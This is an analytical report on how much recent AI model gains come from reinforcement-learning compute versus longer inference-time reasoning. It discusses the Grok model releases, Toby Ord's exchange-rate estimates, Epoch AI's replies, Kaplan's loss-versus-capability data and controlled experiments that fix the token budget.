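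Scientific American noted soon after the launch that users also complained about Grok 4's coding and about how easily they could get around its safeguards. xAI seems to have recognised the coding weakness, since its researchers promised on the livestream that a specialised coding model would follow within weeks. Musk claimed that Grok 4 was better than PhD level in every academic subject but conceded that it might at times "lack common sense".

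Grok 4's results on Vending-Bench, however, suggest that its abilities extended beyond exam questions, although the test is only a simulation. In Vending-Bench, developed by Andon Labs, a model runs a vending-machine business over a long period, managing stock, suppliers and prices. Grok 4 finished with an average net worth of $4,694 over five runs, compared with $2,077 for Claude Opus 4 and $844 for human participants. Andon Labs said that Grok 4 was unusually good at keeping to a strategy.

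Outsiders could do little to find out where the gains came from. Willison (2025), in *Grok 4*, pointed out that users could neither see the model's reasoning nor turn it off. They therefore couldn't compare Grok 4 with a version that had the same RL but answered immediately. xAI had not published its training methods or a model card, the document in which developers usually describe a model and its testing.

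### From Grok 4 to the delayed Grok 5

xAI ended its launch post with a promise to scale RL to "unprecedented levels" and to move from verifiable rewards in controlled domains to complex real-world problems. It started on the second part fairly soon. Grok 4.1, released in November 2025, used the same RL framework, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Hails Major Leap Forward With Grok 4.1 Update*, but added reasoning models that graded the responses. Such graders can reward qualities that no simple program can check.

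By 2026, xAI had become part of SpaceX and been renamed SpaceXAI. That year, the company put much of its emphasis on new pretrained models. Musk said that Grok 4.5 was built on a model with 1.5 trillion parameters (the adjustable weights). IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026) reports that this was three times the size of the model then handling most of Grok's work on X.

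It was probably no larger than the model behind Grok 4, though. DeepLearning.AI lists Grok 4 at 1.7 trillion parameters. Musk said a planned 6-trillion-parameter Grok 5 would be double the size of Grok 3 and Grok 4, which implies about 3 trillion for each. SpaceXAI was building back up from a smaller model.

SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026) describes RL on hundreds of thousands of tasks, mainly multi-step software engineering. Some rollouts ran for hours while training continued on tens of thousands of GPUs. The company said it had focused on "per-token intelligence", getting more out of each token the model writes. On SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, Grok 4.5 used an average of 15,954 tokens per task, compared with 67,020 for Claude Opus 4.8. It solved fewer of the tasks, 64.7% compared with 69.2%.

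Grok 4.6 followed in August. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) says that the model had a longer run of supplemental training before RL, which gave the later stages a stronger foundation. Grok 4.6 scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's combined index, up from 56 for Grok 4.5. Because SpaceXAI changed both the supplemental training and RL, the increase doesn't show how much RL contributed.

In September, Musk said Grok 4.7 had 2.1 trillion parameters. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company credited the model's performance to its new pretrained base, and that it had also made the RL tasks harder and let the model work on them for longer. The release came more than a week late. *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (IT之家, 2026) reports that an RL penalty on long answers may have caused the delay. The penalty was too strong,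 so the model gave up on hard tasks early and didn't check its work carefully.

Musk said in mid-September that Grok 4.8, with 2.5 trillion parameters, would begin RL that week. On 10 November he said that it had entered RL and its scores were improving, but that he was not yet impressed (EconoTimes, *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout*, 2026). He attributed part of the delay to rewriting the company's RL and inference software in C and C++. The new software might let SpaceXAI do more RL with the same chips, but Musk gave no figure for the improvement.

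Grok 5 was due in the first quarter of 2026 but had not been released by early December, when several versions of Grok 4.8 were still in beta testing. 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) reports that Musk said in April the company was training models with 6 trillion and 10 trillion parameters, without specifying which would become Grok 5. In November he admitted that Grok 4.8 was not as good as Claude Opus 5.5 and suggested that Grok 5 might overtake it in two or three months.

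SpaceXAI's announcements of Grok 4.5 and 4.6 and the reports on Grok 4.7 and 4.8 give no figure for RL compute, either in absolute terms or as a share of pretraining. The company has not published Grok 5's training compute either. RL compute can't be worked out from the number of tasks and the type of chip, because a company can run each task a few times or thousands of times. Without a figure, nobody outside the company can tell whether it kept its promise to scale RL beyond Grok 4.

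## Do these statements show whether the gains come from RL or from inference?

No, because knowing how much compute a company used for RL doesn't tell us how much the RL improved the model. Even if xAI did use as much compute for Grok 4's RL as for its pretraining, we still wouldn't know how much of Grok 4's score came from the RL and how much from letting the model write a long chain of thought before every answer.

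Let S(R, T) be a model's score after RL compute R when it uses T tokens per answer. Launch announcements usually compare an older model that had little RL and gives short answers, S(R₀, T₀), with a newer one that had more RL and gives long answers, S(R₁, T₁). To divide the gain, someone also has to test the newer model at the old length:

RL boost = S(R₁, T₀) − S(R₀, T₀)

inference boost = S(R₁, T₁) − S(R₁, T₀)

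How much of the gain we attribute to RL depends on whether we add RL or longer answers first. Suppose a model scores 20% before RL however many tokens it uses, 30% after RL with short answers, and 60% after RL with long ones. Using the formulas, which add RL first, we attribute 10 points to RL and 30 to longer answers. If we lengthen the answers first, the score stays at 20% until we add RL, so we attribute all 40 points to RL. Some of the disagreement about reasoning models comes from this ambiguity, because RL can be necessary for a gain that appears only when users pay for longer answers.

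### Ord's comparison of two Claude models

Outsiders can rarely make this comparison, because they need both a reasoning model and the model it was built on. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Ord used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the reasoning model and assumed that Anthropic had built it on "3.6 Sonnet", the common name for an updated 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024.

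Using data from Epoch AI, Ord plotted 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote and drew a line through them. The line's height at 3.6 Sonnet's token count estimates what 3.7 Sonnet would score with answers of that length. Any gain over 3.6 Sonnet's score up to that height is the RL boost, and the rest comes from longer answers.

| Benchmark | RL boost (points) | Inference boost (points) | Share from longer answers |
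|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH, a set of competition problems, the longest chains had about 30 times as many tokens as 3.6 Sonnet's answers.

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier attributed about half the gain to RL. They credited RL with the improvement that remained when 3.7 Sonnet's thinking mode was off. But even then the model wrote about twice as many tokens as 3.6 Sonnet, as they acknowledged, so part of that improvement came from longer answers, which Ord's method corrects for.

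Ord had to guess which model 3.7 Sonnet was built on, and later evidence supports his guess. 机器之心 reports that the two models have the same pretraining loss, 0.279, in Anthropic's figures, so better pretraining is unlikely to explain much of the difference. The AIME split is less reliable than the others because a straight line fits poorly near 0%. Ord says an S-shaped curve would make the split less extreme, but the RL boost would still be much the smaller part.

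These results describe an early reasoning model, built when companies still did little RL. Ord wrote that it was more important to find out what ten times more RL would do to the line, and that outsiders lacked the data.

### 100 times the inference or 10,000 times the RL

Later that month Ord tried to answer that question from OpenAI's charts. In o1's inference chart, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raises accuracy on AIME from about 20% to 80%, or 30 percentage points per tenfold increase. In the RL chart, a hundredfold increase in RL compute raises accuracy from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase.

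Ord treats the RL slope as half the inference slope. Going from 20% to 80% then takes four tenfold increases in RL but only two in inference, so he estimates that 10,000 times as much RL matches 100 times as much inference. Without the rounding, it takes about 4,300 times as much RL. In general, with half the slope, matching a k-fold increase in inference takes a k²-fold increase in RL, so ten times as much RL gives roughly the same gain as three times as much inference.

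Another OpenAI chart covers the training of both o1 and o3. Over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute, accuracy on a different version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88%, or 15.5 points for each tenfold increase. Ord also compared the finished models at different answer lengths. o3, which was trained with about ten times o1's RL compute, matched o1's scores using about a third of the tokens, as his rule predicts. GPT-5 also needed about a third of o3's tokens on two benchmarks, but Ord inferred GPT-5's RL compute from the rule itself, so that result doesn't test the rule.

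The comparison of o1 and o3 is his best evidence because it comes close to varying RL while holding the token budget fixed. OpenAI's pretraining losses for the two models are also nearly identical, so better pretraining is unlikely to explain the difference. o3 may still have benefited from better RL methods or data, in which case less of the gain came from the extra compute.

Ord has since suggested a partial explanation for the shallow slope. R1-Zero's answers grew from about 500 tokens to 9,000 over its first 8,000 training steps. If answer length rises in proportion to the number of steps, total compute rises with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. If o1's answers also grew longer during training, the gains on its RL chart include some of the benefit of longer thinking, and RL alone contributes even less than Ord's ratio implies.

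### Why "pretraining scale" matters to Ord's forecast

xAI's chart of equal pretraining and RL for Grok 4 is important to Ord because it marks the end of cheap RL. While RL costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase barely raises the training bill but brings the same gain as tripling the cost of every answer. Once the two cost the same, an equal gain multiplies that bill by 5.5.

Ord estimates that RL compute had grown about a millionfold by late 2025 and had at most doubled total training costs. By his reckoning, matching the jump from one GPT generation to the next through RL alone would take another millionfold increase, which would multiply total training costs by about a million. Each GPT generation used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the last. Jones's work on Hex and a study by Epoch AI suggest that this helps about as much as 1,000 times more inference compute,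 and Ord squares that figure to get the increase needed in RL compute.

In the October 2025 blog version of *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning beyond GPT-5 from a further tenfold increase in RL. In the paper version a month later, he allowed for "another jump or two" from a tenfold or hundredfold increase. After that, he expected progress from scaling compute to depend on inference.

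That conclusion assumed that pretraining had stalled, which no longer appears to be true. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI's pretraining losses on a fixed set of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that since early 2026 these losses had been falling about seven times as fast as in 2022–2025. Ord's ratio could still be right, but companies can also improve their models through pretraining.

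### The replies to Ord

Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the RL data are too limited to support a figure like 10,000. Ord had read slopes from a few points on charts without numbers on their compute axes, and such trends often depend on details that outsiders can't see. The paper version partly addresses the problem with the axes by reproducing a labelled copy of the o1 charts, which confirms that both cover a hundredfold range, but it adds no data points.

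Epoch AI also argued that better methods can make the RL slope steeper. In the study by Khatri and colleagues, the best training recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was such a small part of training costs, so Epoch AI thinks the slope has probably become steeper since o3. The forecast depends heavily on this slope. If it doubled, it would equal the inference slope, and matching the gain from 100 times more inference would take only 100 times more RL.

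Epoch AI responds to Ord's worry about lasting inference costs by pointing to the falling price of a given level of capability. If a task costs $50,000 when a model first manages it, a tenfold annual fall would cut the cost to $500 in two years. Epoch AI cautions that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because small models trained on larger models' outputs do especially well on benchmarks. Even if the trend is real, it affects how long the expense lasts and can't show whether RL or longer thinking produced the gain.

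Two other researchers had disagreed with Ord before he published these analyses. By his account, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety said that RL makes models much better at the same token budget. Josh You of Epoch AI said that the growth in token budgets was a one-off and that further gains would come from scaling RL.

Ord's analyses are mixed evidence against the two views, though he considers them clear evidence against both. The Claude data show that longer answers mattered more in the first step to reasoning models. But o3 matched o1 with a third of the tokens, which is a substantial improvement at equal length, as Hendrycks would expect. On a benchmark where tripling the tokens adds about 15 points, o3 would score about 15 points higher than o1 at the same length. You's prediction is about later models, for which Ord had little data.

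An exchange rate between RL and inference also applies only to tasks that a model can do with either more RL or more inference. Epoch AI agrees that more inference is often more efficient for tasks a model can already solve with enough inference. But it says RL makes some tasks possible that no amount of inference could solve before, and no exchange rate exists for those tasks.

### What Amodei's straight line leaves open

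Amodei's statement that scores rise with the logarithm of RL compute is compatible with everything Ord found. It amounts to this:

score = a + b × log₁₀(RL compute)

Amodei described the shape of the curve but gave no value for b, the number of points gained per tenfold increase, and Ord's dispute is about b. The curve is a straight line whether a model gains 15 points per tenfold increase or 30.

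The line doesn't show what caused the gains, either. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) tracked a model through RL on competitive programming. Its answers grew longer during training, and its accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of their average length. A company that plotted performance only against training compute could see steady progress without knowing how much of it came from longer answers.

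The difference between slopes also affects whether a company should spend more on RL or on inference. By Ord's ratio, a company can get the same improvement by spending 100 times as much on RL as it already has, or ten times as much on inference over the model's lifetime as it would at the current answer length.

Cost with more inference: R + 10I

Cost with more RL: 100R + I

RL is cheaper when 99R is less than 9I, so lifetime inference spending must exceed 11 times the original RL cost. For R1-Zero, whose RL run cost about $202,000, the threshold is $2.2 million. If xAI spent $245 million on Grok 4's RL, half of Epoch AI's estimate for its total training cost, the threshold is $2.7 billion, and the larger RL run would cost $24.5 billion. If better methods made the RL slope as steep as the inference slope, ten times more RL would be enough, and RL would be cheaper whenever lifetime inference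 spending exceeded the original RL cost.

This calculation assumes that the extra RL does not make answers longer. If it makes them three times as long, inference takes 3I instead of I, and the threshold rises from 11 to about 14 times R. If it makes them ten times as long, the extra RL never saves compute.

Answers grew longer in the programming study, but companies can train models to give shorter ones. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) used RL that rewarded shorter reasoning as well as correct answers in a 4-billion-parameter model, and cut the average answer from about 3,700 tokens to under 2,000. Ordinary RL, which doesn't reward brevity, may not shorten answers.

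### Kaplan's comparison of pretraining loss and capability

In December 2026 Kaplan compared pretraining loss with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The comparison supported his objection to a limit based on loss.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
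| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measure loss on different data and in different units, so losses can only be compared within a company. From GPT-4o to o3, AECI rose by 22 points while loss barely changed. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower on AECI. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan concluded a model's loss usually indicates its minimum capability but not its maximum.

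These figures are good evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic made large gains after pretraining. Epoch AI's public index gives similar scores of 142.7 for o1 and 147.1 for o3, so the rise isn't specific to Anthropic's scoring. But o1 and o3 had more RL than GPT-4o and also spent much longer on inference, and Kaplan's comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two.

Indexes of this kind aren't designed to separate the gains due to RL from those due to inference. Epoch AI takes a model's highest score on each benchmark across all settings, including thinking time, to capture the best the model can do. Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configurations and OpenAI models in their public ones. A reasoning model's score therefore reflects its long answers as well as its training.

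Lorica writes that "much of the gain" from GPT-4o to o3 "came from reinforcement learning". This claim is reasonable if it means that o3 needed RL to make good use of long chains of thought. If it means that o3 would be nearly as far ahead when limited to GPT-4o's answer lengths, Kaplan's data don't support it.

The Claude figures can be compared with Ord's analysis, which covered 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. AECI rose by 7.6 points between those two models, and longer answers accounted for most of the improvement on Ord's three benchmarks. AECI covers many other tests, though, so his percentages can't be applied to it directly. The earlier rise of 2.9 points, from 3.5 to 3.6 Sonnet, came before Anthropic had released a reasoning model, so the new thinking mode can't explain it.

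### Experiments that control the token budget

Controlled experiments avoid many of these problems because researchers can change one thing at a time. In their main experiments, Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems and capped its thinking at 12,288 tokens. Every 100 training steps, they tested it on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 attempts at each. The setup comes close to varying RL at a fixed token budget, although answers could still grow longer below the limit.

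In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, success rates rose with RL compute and then levelled off. The steepness B of their S-shaped curve was about 2 in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, which means a model makes half of its eventual gain by the curve's midpoint, 90% by three times the midpoint's compute and 99% by ten times. OpenAI's scores kept rising over a 10,000-fold range of compute. One possible reason is that Khatri and colleagues reused a single set of about 53,000 problems, while OpenAI could add harder ones and change its methods between o1 and o3.

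Shorter runs often end before the levelling-off begins. Cheng and colleagues found that a straight line and an S-shaped curve both fit their RL results almost perfectly. Both reliably predicted maths results at up to twice the compute, but their predictions for coding and planning were less consistent.

Khatri and colleagues also raised the limit on generated text from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000. The model improved more slowly at first but had a higher ceiling, so the benefit of more RL depended on how much text the model could generate during training. A larger pretrained model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of its RL compute. The rate at which inference can substitute for RL is unlikely to be the same across models that differ this much.

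*Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) comes closer to separating the effects of training from those of inference. It trained reasoning models on maths with different limits on the length of their chains of thought, then tested them all with the same limit of 4,096 tokens. On problems like those in training, accuracy stopped improving once the training limit reached 256 tokens, but on other kinds of problems it kept rising with the training limit. A higher token limit at test time can't explain these gains from training with longer reasoning, which a test on familiar problems would have missed.

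Although every model had the same 4,096-token limit in the test, those trained with the largest limit may have used more of it, because their answers had grown longer during training. Longer rollouts also take more compute, so the models differed in the amount of RL compute as well as in the length of reasoning they had practised. The longest training limit was only a sixteenth of the 65,536 tokens that DeepSeek allowed R1-Zero late in its training.
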